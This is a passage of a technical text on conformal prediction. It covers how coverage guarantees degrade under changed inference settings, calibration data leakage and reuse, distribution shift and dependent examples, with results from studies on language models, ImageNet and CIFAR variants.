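Operators of language models often change settings for reasons unrelated to the data. They quantize the weights, which lowers their precision, to save memory, and the temperature may be a default or the user's choice. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured how these changes affect coverage. They tested eight small language models at the twelve combinations of three precisions (16, 8 and 4 bits) and four temperatures (0.5,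 1, 1.5 and 2).

The four tasks had fixed answer options. MMLU-Pro has exam questions with up to ten options, and CommonsenseQA has everyday reasoning questions with five. In DBpedia-14, the model chooses the category of an encyclopedia text, and in MobileActions it chooses the phone function that fits a request. The experiments used the LAC score and a target coverage of 90%.

Doula and Mühlhäuser fixed the deployed models at 4-bit weights and temperature 0.5, then computed a threshold at each of the twelve settings. The table gives coverage averaged over the eight models.

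| Task | Threshold from the deployed setting | Average over the 11 other settings | Worst of the 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

The drops in coverage on MMLU-Pro are far too large to be due to chance, since the standard deviation of realised coverage with 2,500 calibration questions is only 0.6 points. The average prediction set shrank from 7.1 options to 4.0. A user without labels would notice only the smaller sets, which look like an improvement.

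On MobileActions the mismatch did little harm on average, and for some models it raised coverage. With Qwen2.5-7B, average coverage under mismatched thresholds was 93.9% on MobileActions and 94.6% on DBpedia-14. Doula and Mühlhäuser offer no theory that predicts whether coverage will rise or fall, but accuracy may explain their results. If the top label is right less than 90% of the time, the threshold has to admit some runners-up, and a lower temperature reduces their probabilities, so coverage falls. Above 90% accuracy, the threshold only has to separate confident top labels from less confident ones. A lower temperature raises the probabilities of top labels, so more of them pass and coverage rises.

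The second kind of model fails when the temperature goes up instead. Doula and Mühlhäuser found that coverage for Qwen2.5-7B on DBpedia-14, averaged over all four deployment temperatures, was 56.7% with mismatched thresholds and 22.0% with the worst ones. The sets in the worst case held 0.22 labels on average, so most were empty. For example, with logits 2, 1 and 0, a cut-off of 0.80 chosen at temperature 0.5 admits the top label, whose probability is 0.87. At temperature 2 that probability is 0.51, so the set is empty.

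Choosing a different score does not remove the problem. With APS on CommonsenseQA, DeepSeek-R1-7B had 98.0% coverage with the matched threshold, but an average of 83.0% with mismatched thresholds and 73.8% in the worst case.

The audit provides less evidence about quantization alone. At temperature 0.5, the losses on MMLU-Pro were almost the same when averaged over all three deployment precisions, so 4-bit weights are not the main cause. However, nine of the eleven mismatched settings also differ in temperature, so these averages do not isolate the effect of precision.

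### Taking the largest threshold

If the software that builds the prediction sets can read the current setting, it can store one threshold per setting and use the matching one. When the model is behind an interface that does not report its settings, Doula and Mühlhäuser compute a threshold for every setting that might occur and always use the largest.

For each setting on the list, the threshold computed under that setting gives at least 90% coverage. The largest of these thresholds admits every label that the setting's own threshold admits, and possibly more, so it also gives at least 90% coverage under every setting on the list. This guarantee does not apply to other settings.

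Using the largest threshold enlarges the prediction sets more in some settings than in others. With 4-bit weights and temperature 0.5, it increased the average MMLU-Pro set only from 7.1 to 7.5 options, because low temperatures already need high thresholds on this task. The next table averages over the four deployment temperatures, still with 4-bit weights.

| Task | Average set, setting's own threshold | Average set, largest threshold | Coverage, largest threshold |
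|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 7.1 | 8.9 | 97.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 2.0 | 3.8 | 97.4% |
| DBpedia-14 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 95.2% |
| MobileActions | 1.0 | 1.6 | 93.4% |

A set with 8.9 of at most ten options excludes almost none of them. Doula and Mühlhäuser also tried inferring the plausible settings from the model's output and taking the largest threshold among only those. This divides the permitted error between two steps, so the sets were larger still, at 8.6 options on MMLU-Pro when the model was deployed at temperature 0.5.

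Pooling the calibration scores from all twelve settings is less demanding but has a weaker guarantee. It gives 90% coverage on average if deployment uses the same mixture of settings. When deployment was fixed at 4-bit weights and temperature 0.5, the pooled threshold gave only 68.6% coverage on MMLU-Pro. Knowing the setting is therefore much more useful than any of these hedges, so it is worth fixing or logging when possible.

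### Calibration examples in the training data

Even with unchanged settings, the threshold can be wrong if the network trained on some of the calibration examples. Their unusually low scores pull the threshold down, so the prediction sets for new inputs leave out too many true labels. This is hard to rule out for models trained on large parts of the web, because their training data may include public test sets.

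Adame, Csillag and Goedert (2025), in *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformal Generative Models*, prove a limit on the damage. Their method marks the trustworthy regions of photographs that a generative model has enlarged, but the limit also applies to prediction sets. If n_new of the n calibration examples are truly new, the error rate is at most

α · (n + 1) / (n_new + 1).

The bound comes from a worst case in which every leaked example scores lower than every other example. Suppose 100 of 1,000 calibration examples leaked and the target coverage is 90%. The threshold is the 901st smallest of all 1,000 scores, so it is the 801st smallest of the 900 scores that did not leak. A new score falls at or below it with probability 801/901, or 88.9%.

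A small leak therefore raises the error rate only slightly. The rate is at most 11.1% if a tenth of the examples leaked and 20% if half did, but it can reach 99% if nine tenths did. The actual rate should be below these limits, because networks do not score every training example below every new one. Users rarely know what share leaked, but they can avoid the problem by calibrating on newly collected examples or private ones that never appeared online.

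Calibration scores that are too high make the prediction sets too large. If 100 of 1,000 calibration images have wrong labels and very high scores, the threshold at rank 901 is the score of a mislabelled image, and the sets include almost every label. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (Clarkson, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general case, in which a small share of calibration scores comes from another distribution, and proposes a corrected procedure for classification.

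### Fine-tuning on the calibration set

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained network further on examples from the user's own task. Reusing those examples to set the threshold is a much more serious error than letting a few training examples leak into the calibration set, because it affects every calibration score.

Suppose fine-tuning continues until the network gives the true label of every calibration image a probability of at least 0.95. The LAC threshold is then at most 0.05, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.95 to enter a set, and no set can hold two labels. If the network classifies 80% of new images correctly, coverage cannot exceed 80%, and it will be lower because many correct predictions have probabilities below 0.95.

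Zeng and colleagues measured how the loss grows with the amount of tuning. The table shows how many percentage points further coverage was from the target when the same images were used for both tuning and calibration than when separate images were used. They used the APS score and calibration sets of 2,500 images for CIFAR-100 and 5,000 for ImageNet.

| What the user tunes | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
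|---|---|---|
| One temperature | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Two numbers per label (vector scaling) | 1.13 | 6.63 |
| A layer of the network | 5.5 | 21.3 |
| A layer, keeping the order of the labels | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Tuning a layer moved coverage on ImageNet more than 21 points further from the target. In the last row, the tuning could change the probabilities but not the ranking of the labels for any image, and the loss of coverage almost disappeared, so the number of adjustable weights is not the only cause. Without that constraint, tuning can move the true labels of the calibration images to the top of the ranking, an advantage that new images do not share.

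### Choosing the temperature or the score on the calibration set

A milder way to reuse the calibration images is to try several temperatures or RAPS penalties and keep the one that gives the smallest sets on them. As with choosing between two models on the calibration set, the selected setting does best partly by chance, so its threshold tends to be slightly too low for new images.

With M candidate settings and n calibration examples, Zeng and colleagues prove that reuse costs at most

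√( ln(2M) / (2n) ) + 1/√( 2n · ln(2M) ).

For 100 candidates and 1,000 examples, the bound is 6.1 percentage points. It is loose, since the coverage losses they measured for such simple choices were negligible. For two labels, they prove that tuning a temperature does not reduce coverage. This follows from the earlier argument that every temperature gives the same sets once the user recalibrates.

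Very low temperatures can make prediction sets very large, even when calibration and deployment use the same temperature. *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* reports that lowering the temperature from 1.3 to 0.5 reduced the average APS set for VGG16 from 20 labels to 5. But for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the sets grew again as the temperature fell from 0.2 to 0.12. Dabah and Tirer stopped at 0.3 because at lower temperatures the threshold reached its maximum and the sets became very large, presumably through numerical error.

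Rounding at a very low temperature can put every label in the prediction set. At temperature 0.05, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give the second label a probability of about two in a billion. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the top label's probability then rounds to exactly 1, and so do the APS scores of all three labels. If more than a tenth of the calibration scores are also exactly 1, the threshold is 1 and the set includes all three labels. Anyone searching for the best temperature should therefore set a lower limit on it.

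### Adapting a network while keeping the scores exchangeable

Some users have to adapt the network because it performs poorly on their task. This is common with vision-language models such as CLIP, which classify an image by comparing its features with those of a text description of each label. *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues, 2025) tested three such medical models on nine collections of microscope, retina and chest X-ray images. Adapting a simple classifier to 16 labelled images per class raised accuracy by about 17 percentage points. When the same images also set the threshold, coverage fell below the target.

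Instead of dividing the labelled images between adaptation and calibration, the user can adapt without labels, on the calibration images and the new images together. Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models*, do this with a method called Conf-OT:

1. CLIP computes the similarity of every calibration image and every new image to each label's description. This gives a table with one row per label and one column per image.
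2. The method turns the similarities into positive weights. It rescales each row so that its total matches the label's frequency in the calibration set, then rescales each column so that all images have the same total. It does this three times.
3. Each column, rescaled to add up to 1, supplies the new probabilities for its image.
4. The calibration columns give the threshold, and the other columns give the prediction sets.

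The rescaling treats calibration and new images alike, so shuffling the images only shuffles the columns, and the scores stay exchangeable. The one exception is the label frequencies, which come from the calibration set alone.

On 15 image datasets with a 90% target and the LAC score, coverage was 89.9% without the adaptation and 90.0% with it, while the average set shrank from 5.5 labels to 4.4. Assuming that all labels are equally frequent removes the exception but also most of this reduction, since the sets then averaged 5.3 labels. The calculation added 1.1 seconds for 50,000 ImageNet images on ordinary processors. The adaptation needs a batch of new images, but batches of 8 or 16 were enough to keep the sets small.

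Adapting the model without labels does not by itself guarantee the target coverage. TransCLIP, an existing label-free method that uses similarities between neighbouring images, gave 89.2% coverage in the same test, and its prediction sets were slightly larger than those of the unadapted model.

*Trustworthy Few-Shot Transfer of Medical VLMs through Split Conformal Prediction* (Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz, 2025) describes a related method for medical models, which adjusts the classifier's weights instead of the output table. The method chooses weights that make the prediction for each image more confident while keeping the average prediction close to the label frequencies in the calibration set. Over nine collections and 100 random calibration sets, average coverage was 89.8% with adaptation and 89.4% without it, and adaptation reduced the average prediction set from 4.0 labels to 3.3.

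Adapting on labelled images still reduces set size more than adapting on unlabelled images. In Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu's comparison, frozen CLIP produced prediction sets averaging 4.8 labels. Two label-free methods reduced this average to between 3.6 and 3.9, while adapting on half of the labelled images reduced it to 2.2. The label-free methods gave steadier coverage because they could use all the labelled images to set the threshold. They reached at least 89.5% coverage in 81% to 82% of the repetitions, compared with 77% for the method that split the labelled images.

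Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues used full conformal prediction for medical models and replaced the training in each refit with a formula. The formula sets a label's weights to the features of its text description plus the sum of the features of its labelled images. On a task with 16 labels, each image took 30 milliseconds instead of 2.8 seconds. The prediction sets were up to 27% smaller than those of the unadapted models.

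Coverage still missed the target on some of the medical collections, even for unadapted models whose settings never changed. Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues attribute this partly to the small calibration sets and partly to differences between the calibration and test data. The test images came from new patients, and only the calibration sets had equal numbers of images per class.

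## How changed or dependent data alter coverage

A frozen classifier can lose coverage when the inputs or their labels change, because the threshold q̂ stays fixed after calibration while the new examples have a different distribution of scores.

### What a fixed threshold covers

As before, F(t) is the share of examples from the calibration source whose true label scores t or less, and realised coverage on unchanged data is F(q̂). G(t) is the same share for deployment data. If the data change, realised coverage becomes G(q̂), the share of new examples whose true label scores at or below the old threshold.

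Coverage can therefore fall, hold or rise. With the LAC threshold of 0.80 from the 19 images, coverage falls if fog moves many true labels from a score of 0.60 to 0.90, because the sets lose those labels. If fog moves them only from 0.10 to 0.50, coverage holds, although the network assigns the true labels much lower probabilities. If the new photographs are clearer than the old ones, scores drop and coverage rises above the target. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) point out that a user cannot know the direction in advance without further assumptions.

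Correia and Louizos (2025) note in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* that every kind of shift affects coverage through the distribution of the scores. Suppose a new camera prints the date in the corner of each photograph. If the network ignores that corner, the scores and the coverage stay the same, even though anyone could easily tell the new images from the old ones.

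### Kinds of distribution shift

Researchers classify shifts by which part of the data changes:

- In a covariate shift, the inputs change, but a given input has the same label probabilities as before. An example is a wildlife classifier calibrated on daytime photographs and used at dusk.
- In a label shift, the frequencies of the labels change, but the images within each label look the same as before. This happens if minks become more common in the area while each mink looks as it always did.
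- In a changed mix of subgroups, each group keeps its own images and labels, but the groups' shares change. A hospital might start to receive most of its scans from an older machine that used to supply a tenth of them.
- In a changed relation between inputs and labels, often called concept shift, the same image gets a different label. For example, annotators might switch from naming the largest animal in a photograph to naming the one nearest the centre.

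A change in the mix of groups is a covariate shift if the group can be identified from the image and the relation between images and labels is the same in every group. It is a label shift if the groups are the labels themselves.

Label shift also changes the true label probabilities for an ambiguous image. Suppose a blurred photograph is equally likely to show a marmot or a mink, and minks then become four times as common relative to marmots. The photograph now has an 80% probability of showing a mink, but the frozen network still assigns the two labels equal probability.

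### A changed mix of easy and hard images

Suppose 90% of the images at calibration are easy and 10% are hard. With the threshold in use, the sets contain the true label for 95% of the easy images and 45% of the hard ones. Overall coverage is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 85.5% + 4.5% = 90%.

Now hard images become 40% of the data, and nothing changes within either group. Coverage becomes

0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 45% = 57% + 18% = 75%.

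The error rate has risen from 10% to 25%, although the network performs as before on each kind of image. If h is the share of hard images, coverage is 95% − 50% × h, so each increase of ten percentage points in h lowers coverage by five points. If the hard images disappeared, coverage would rise to 95%.

The loss of coverage depends on the gap between the two groups' coverages. If the sets covered both groups at 90%, every mix would give 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain in their textbook that coverage at the target for every label protects against any label shift, and coverage at the target for every input protects against any covariate shift. Separate thresholds for each class therefore give some protection in advance, but the sets can be very large when classes have few calibration examples, as on PlantNet-300K.

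### A bound on the loss

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. "The true label scores at or below q̂" is one such event. Its probability is F(q̂) under the old data and G(q̂) under the new, so

G(q̂) ≥ F(q̂) − d,

where d is the total variation distance between the old and new scores of the true labels. This holds for every threshold. For i.i.d. calibration examples, F(q̂) averages at least 1 − α over calibration sets, so average coverage on the new data is at least 1 − α − d.

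In the example, the shares of easy and hard images each change by 0.30, so the probability of any event changes by 0.30 times the difference between its probabilities for easy and hard images. That difference is at most 1, so d is at most 0.30 and coverage must be at least 60%. Coverage actually falls by 0.30 × (0.95 − 0.45), or 0.15. It would fall by 0.30 only if the prediction sets included the true label for every easy image and for no hard one.

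Coverage depends only on events of the form "the score is at most t", so the change in coverage can be bounded with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between F(t) and G(t) over all t. This distance never exceeds the total variation distance and can be much smaller. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) uses it to bound the loss of coverage for i.i.d. calibration scores. For example, suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and new software rounds them to two decimals. The total variation distance is 1, because the rounded scores take only 101 values, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.005, so coverage changes by at most half a percentage point.

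### The general theorem

These bounds assume that all calibration examples come from one source. Barber and colleagues proved a bound that needs no assumption about the joint distribution of the examples. Write the n calibration scores and the new score as a list, and let d_i be the total variation distance between the distribution of this list and that of the same list with the ith calibration score and the new score swapped. Then

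coverage ≥ 1 − α − (d_1 + … + d_n)/(n + 1).

The proof extends the rank argument:

1. The true label enters the set exactly when its score is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores, ignoring ties. Which values are the k smallest does not depend on the order of the list.
2. Swapping the new score with the ith calibration score changes the probability of any event by at most d_i, including the event that the last score in the list is among the k smallest.
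3. After a swap with a randomly chosen position, the last score is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 values, so the earlier counting argument applies and coverage would be at least 1 − α. Averaging the d_i over the positions gives the possible loss.

When the examples are exchangeable, every d_i is 0 and the ordinary guarantee holds. If no scores tie, coverage is also less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) plus the same average, so a mild departure from exchangeability can cause only mild undercoverage or overcoverage.

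The swap theorem is more general than the simpler bound, but its guarantee can be weaker. For independent scores, d_i is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the distributions of the ith calibration score and the new score. With d = 0.30, this limit is 0.51, so the theorem guarantees only 39% coverage in the example, compared with 60% from the simpler bound and an actual 75%. Paul and Kuchibhotla show that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance can replace the whole expression when the calibration scores are i.i.d. The swap theorem is more useful when every example comes from a slightly different distribution, as in gradual drift, or when examples depend on each other.

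Barber and colleagues prefer to measure the distance between scores, although they also give a version of their guarantee for the raw data. The distance between scores is never larger than the distance between examples, and for images it is usually much smaller. For the camera that prints dates, the distance between examples is 1, so the raw-data version gives no coverage guarantee, while the distance between scores is 0.

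All these bounds subtract a fixed amount from coverage, which makes them weak for strict targets. A distance of 0.05 allows the error rate to rise from 10% to 15% at a 90% target, but from 1% to 6% at a 99% target.

### Why the bounds need labels from the new data

The distance d compares the scores of true labels, so the user cannot estimate it from unlabelled new images alone. Under concept shift, for example when annotators change their labelling rule, the images and the network's outputs stay the same, so no test on them can detect the change, although coverage may be very different.

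Unlabelled images give some information about coverage, because the network scores every possible label and the true one must be among them. Correia and Louizos use each image's lowest and highest scores to bound the unknown distribution of true-label scores. For a single threshold, coverage therefore lies between the share of prediction sets that contain every label and the share that are not empty. With 1,000 labels, these shares are usually close to 0% and 100%.

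Correia and Louizos also try a narrower range for coverage. One end treats the true label as a random draw from the network's softmax probabilities, as if the network were perfectly calibrated. The other treats it as a uniform random draw from all labels, as if the network's predictions were uninformative. If the prediction sets on the new data contain 2 of 1,000 labels on average, with an average total softmax probability of 93%, the range runs from 0.2% to 93%. The true scores lay between the two ends in most of their tests, but this isn't guaranteed, and they acknowledge that such bounds may be loose.

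Tighter bounds need an assumption about the shift. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) derives lower bounds on coverage from unlabelled data by assuming that the features of each class move only a limited distance. Checking that assumption would require labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a lower bound on the number of new labels needed when the images and their relation to the labels may both change without restriction.

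A user who has labels for the new data can measure coverage directly instead of relying on the bounds. With 100 labelled images from the new source and a true coverage of 75%, measured coverage has a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points, precise enough to distinguish 75% from 90%. The bounds are still useful for planning. Barber and colleagues suggest that a rough idea of the likely change, such as a slow drift over time, is enough to decide which calibration examples to weight most. They add that if the new data are completely unlike the old data, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

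### Dependent calibration examples

Dependence among calibration examples can also make coverage less reliable, even when the distribution never changes. For example, a hospital may collect 1,000 scans from only 50 patients, or a team may label 1,000 neighbouring frames from a few videos. Scans of the same patient tend to be similarly easy or hard to classify, so they provide less information about future patients than the same number of scans from different people.

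Ramos and colleagues work out the extreme case, in which all m images of a patient have practically the same score. With b patients there are n = m × b scores, but only b distinct values. The kth smallest score is then the ⌈k/m⌉th smallest of these b values, and realised coverage for new patients follows

Beta(⌈k/m⌉, b + 1 − ⌈k/m⌉).

The table applies this formula to 1,000 images with a 90% target, so k = 901.

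| Patients | Images per patient | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | under 0.01% |
| 100 | 10 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 5.5% |
| 50 | 20 | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 11% |
| 25 | 40 | 88.5% | 6.1 points | 25% |
| 10 | 100 | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 20% |

With 50 patients, 1,000 images calibrate no better than 50 independent ones. Average coverage stays near the target in every row, but it can fall below the target, as it does with 25 patients, because an image from a new patient is not exchangeable with calibration images that come in groups of 40. With a single patient, average coverage would be 50%.

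Real images of one patient are not identical, so the loss is usually smaller. If ρ is the correlation between two images of the same patient in whether their true labels score below the threshold, the effective number of independent images is approximately

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 20 images per patient and a within-patient correlation of ρ = 0.2, 1,000 calibration images give about as much information as 208 independent ones. The standard deviation of realised coverage is then about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 independent images.

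Splitting the images at random hides this problem, because scans of the same patients end up in both the calibration and test sets. Splitting by patient gives a more accurate estimate of coverage for new patients. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) describes a version of split conformal prediction for such grouped data, including repeated measurements.

In a video, the new frame may also depend on the calibration frames. Ramos and colleagues model this with normally distributed scores, each equal to a times the previous score plus independent noise. Suppose a = 0.9 and the threshold is the exact 90% quantile, about 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. If the last calibration score was 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the next frame's coverage is only 44%. If the last score was average, the next frame's coverage is 99.8%. The last score's influence shrinks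 by a factor of 0.9 with each frame, so 25 frames after the high score, coverage is back to 88%. However long the user waits, dependence among the calibration frames still widens the spread of realised coverage.

### Why more old data does not help

Ramos and colleagues separate the two problems mathematically. Dependence among calibration examples changes the beta law, mostly by widening it. A shift in the test data leaves the threshold's position among the old scores unchanged, so F(q̂) still follows the usual beta law, but the shift converts each value of F(q̂) into a corresponding value of G(q̂). Adding independent patients fixes the first problem, but more data from the old source cannot fix the second because it does not change how F(q̂) maps to G(q̂).

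Their example is a program that predicts a number, with the size of its error as the score. The errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and in use they become r times as large. A threshold that covers 90% of the old data then covers

2Φ(1.645/r) − 1

of the new, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. Errors 10% larger than before cost about 3 percentage points of coverage, and errors 20% smaller raise coverage to 96%. The next table shows the range of realised coverage for the middle 95% of calibration sets when errors grow by 20%.

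| Calibration examples from the old source | Coverage of old data | Coverage of new data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% to 95% | 75% to 90% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 81% to 85% |
| 4,000 | 89% to 91% | 82% to 84% |
| Unlimited | 90% | 83% |

More calibration data from the old distribution makes the threshold more precise, but coverage on the new data then settles at 83%. With 100 examples, about 2% of calibration sets still reach 90% coverage on the new data by chance, and with 1,000 practically none do. Raising the threshold's rank from 901 to 916, which protects against an unlucky calibration set, raises typical coverage on the new data only to about 85%. In the example with easy and hard images, coverage would still be 75% even with a million old images.

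Adding older calibration data can worsen coverage when the source drifts. Suppose the distance between the newest example and one collected j steps earlier is at most ε × j. By the theorem of Barber and colleagues, the loss of coverage with n calibration examples is then at most ε × n, which grows with n because a larger calibration set includes older examples. With ε = 0.0001, the limit is 10 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 40 points for 4,000, although the actual loss may be much smaller. The same increase in examples halves the random spread in coverage.

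A small calibration sample from the new source gives better coverage than a large one from the old source. In the example with larger errors, a threshold computed from 100 new examples gives 90.1% coverage on average, usually between 84% and 95%, while one computed from 4,000 old examples almost always gives between 82% and 84%.

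## Measured coverage on shifted data

Researchers measure a loss of coverage by calibrating on one labelled dataset, keeping the threshold fixed, and counting how often the prediction sets contain the true label on a second labelled dataset that differs from the first in a known way.

### ImageNet and its variants

In 2023 Kasa and Taylor did this for six networks that were standard at the time: two ResNets and four vision transformers from the ViT and DeiT families. They kept the thresholds from the ImageNet comparison described earlier, where 25,000 calibration images leave a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points in realised coverage. The target was 90%. They then used the same thresholds on five changed datasets:

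- ImageNetV2 contains 10,000 new photographs, which another team collected by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as possible.
- ImageNet-W consists of the validation images with a translucent watermark added.
- ImageNet-R contains 30,000 drawings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 of the 1,000 labels.
- ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs from 200 labels, chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them although people can identify them.
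- ImageNet-C consists of the validation images with artificial corruptions, such as noise or blur, at five levels of severity.

The table shows results for the least and most accurate of the six networks on the first four of these datasets. Each LAC and APS cell gives coverage and average set size.

| Images | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50, LAC | ResNet-50, APS | ViT-B accuracy | ViT-B, LAC | ViT-B, APS |
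|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.1% | 89.9%, 2.1 | 89.9%, 9.1 | 84.6% | 90.0%, 1.2 | 90.0%, 4.6 |
| ImageNetV2 | 63.2% | 80.9%, 2.5 | 86.3%, 15.8 | 74.0% | 80.5%, 1.2 | 87.7%, 9.1 |
| ImageNet-W | 48.7% | 65.7%, 3.1 | 73.4%, 12.8 | 79.3% | 85.5%, 1.2 | 91.2%, 9.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2% | 50.4%, 3.4 | 71.0%, 26.6 | 56.8% | 58.1%, 1.0 | 83.6%, 27.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.03% | 2.9%, 3.1 | 20.3%, 16.1 | 43.1% | 48.6%, 1.2 | 80.3%, 16.4 |

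On ImageNetV2, LAC coverage was between 80.5% and 81.5% for all six networks. The collectors had tried to reproduce ImageNet, but the miscoverage rate almost doubled, from 10% to 19%. Kasa and Taylor caution that ImageNetV2 may not be a true distribution shift, but the sampling error for 10,000 images is only about 0.4 points, so exchangeable images would almost never produce a nine-point gap. At a 99% target, a ResNet-50 covered about 97% of the ImageNetV2 images. Its miscoverage rate roughly tripled, even though its average prediction set grew from 32 labels to 51.

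LAC coverage ranged from 50% to 58% on ImageNet-R and from 3% to 49% on ImageNet-A. More accurate networks generally lost less coverage on these harder datasets. The watermark alone lowered coverage by 24 points for ResNet-50 and by fewer than five for ViT-B. On ImageNetV2, more accurate networks had no such advantage with LAC.

RAPS coverage for the four transformers was usually between LAC and APS coverage. For ViT-B it was 84% on ImageNetV2, 68% on ImageNet-R and 64% on ImageNet-A, with two or three labels per set. The RAPS results for the ResNets are less trustworthy because they are inconsistent. Kasa and Taylor give an average coverage of 49% for ResNet-50 on noisy images, but their figures for the five noise levels average 64%.

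### How coverage falls as corruption gets worse

ImageNet-C includes each image at five levels of corruption, so we can measure how coverage changes with the size of the shift. The next table gives LAC coverage, again with a 90% target.

| Network and corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, brightness | 87% | 86% | 84% | 81% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, motion blur | 81% | 71% | 53% | 34% | 25% |
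| ResNet-50, noise | 78% | 69% | 52% | 31% | 12% |
| ResNet-50, contrast | 81% | 75% | 63% | 30% | 7% |
| ViT-B, brightness | 88% | 87% | 86% | 85% | 82% |
| ViT-B, motion blur | 85% | 82% | 75% | 63% | 54% |
| ViT-B, noise | 85% | 82% | 77% | 68% | 52% |
| ViT-B, contrast | 85% | 84% | 80% | 64% | 28% |

The mildest level of corruption lowered coverage by 3 to 12 points for ResNet-50 and by 2 to 5 points for ViT-B. Brightness changes had little effect at any level, probably because they leave shapes and textures visible. Loss of contrast barely affected ViT-B's coverage up to level 3, but coverage then fell by 16 points at level 4 and by another 36 at the highest level. Coverage that holds up under a mild shift may therefore still drop sharply as the shift grows.

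Siahkali and colleagues found a similar pattern on smaller images, using an 80% coverage target and 5,000 calibration images. They randomly changed each image's contrast, brightness and position and added noise, with a single strength setting for all the changes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, coverage was 76% at strength 0.3, 52% at 0.9 and 30% at 1.5. On CIFAR-100, it was 75% at strength 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

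### Accuracy and set size as warning signs

In Kasa and Taylor's results, LAC coverage fell by nearly as many points as accuracy did. Counting each type of corruption as one dataset, averaged over its five levels, gives 48 combinations of a network and a shifted dataset. The two drops differ by less than five points in 47 of them. For example, noise lowered ViT-B's accuracy and coverage by 17.2 points each. The exception is ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, where accuracy fell by 76 points, to nearly zero, and coverage fell by 87.

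We would expect this when sets are small. With a 90% target and an accurate network, most LAC sets hold one or two labels, so coverage depends mainly on whether the top label is right. A user who knows how much accuracy a network loses under a given shift, for instance from a published benchmark, can therefore roughly predict the loss of LAC coverage at this target. This prediction does not work for APS, which can keep its coverage even when accuracy falls sharply.

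Corruption often makes a network less certain, which lowers coverage with LAC and enlarges the sets with APS. Suppose the LAC threshold requires a label to have a probability of at least 0.20, the APS threshold is 0.95, and a noisy image makes the network spread its probability evenly over 100 labels. Each label then has a probability of 0.01, so the LAC set is empty and the APS set contains 95 labels.

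On images with reduced contrast, DeiT-B's LAC coverage was 76.5%, below the target, with 1.1 labels per set. Its APS coverage was 98.4%, well above the target, but the average set held 216 labels, compared with 12 on the original images. On ImageNetV2, APS kept DeiT-S at the target, with 90.1% coverage, but the average set grew from 91 labels to 133. Sets this large are of little use for making decisions, even though they meet the coverage target.

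APS sometimes keeps its coverage with a smaller increase in set size. With ViT-B on brightened images, coverage was 89.9% and the average set grew only from 4.6 labels to 8.3. But APS does not protect against confident mistakes. If the network gives a wrong label a probability of 0.97, the running total immediately passes the 0.95 threshold and the set excludes the true label. This may be why APS covered only 20% of the ImageNet-A images for ResNet-50.

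With LAC, the size of the prediction sets does not reliably indicate lost coverage. Kasa and Taylor describe larger sets as a sign of the network's greater uncertainty, and for ResNet-50 the average LAC set grew under noise, from 2.1 labels to 2.9. But for ViT-B under reduced contrast, the average set shrank from 1.19 labels to 1.04 while average coverage fell to 68%.

### Recollected CIFAR images

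CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are recollected versions of CIFAR-10, each with 2,000 new images and the same ten labels. Siahkali and colleagues calibrated ten small networks on original CIFAR-10 images with a coverage target of 80%. Their score for a candidate label was the highest logit among the other labels minus the candidate label's logit.

Average coverage was 66.2% on CIFAR-10.1 and 63.9% on CIFAR-10.2, about 14 and 16 points below the 80% target. Each run used 1,000 images to measure coverage, so the sampling error is about 1.5 points, too small to explain these gaps. The sets held 0.89 labels on average, so at least 11% of them were empty. Reaching 80% coverage would have required an average of 1.35 labels per set on CIFAR-10.1 and 1.48 on CIFAR-10.2.

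The error rate rose from 20% to 34% on CIFAR-10.1 and to 36% on CIFAR-10.2, increases by factors of 1.7 and 1.8. The factor for ImageNetV2 with LAC was 1.9. The similarity may be a coincidence because the networks, scores and targets differ, but in both cases following the same collection procedure was not enough to preserve coverage. In Siahkali and colleagues' tests, the recollected images raised the error rate more than the artificial changes of strength 0.3 did.

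### Models trained on images and text

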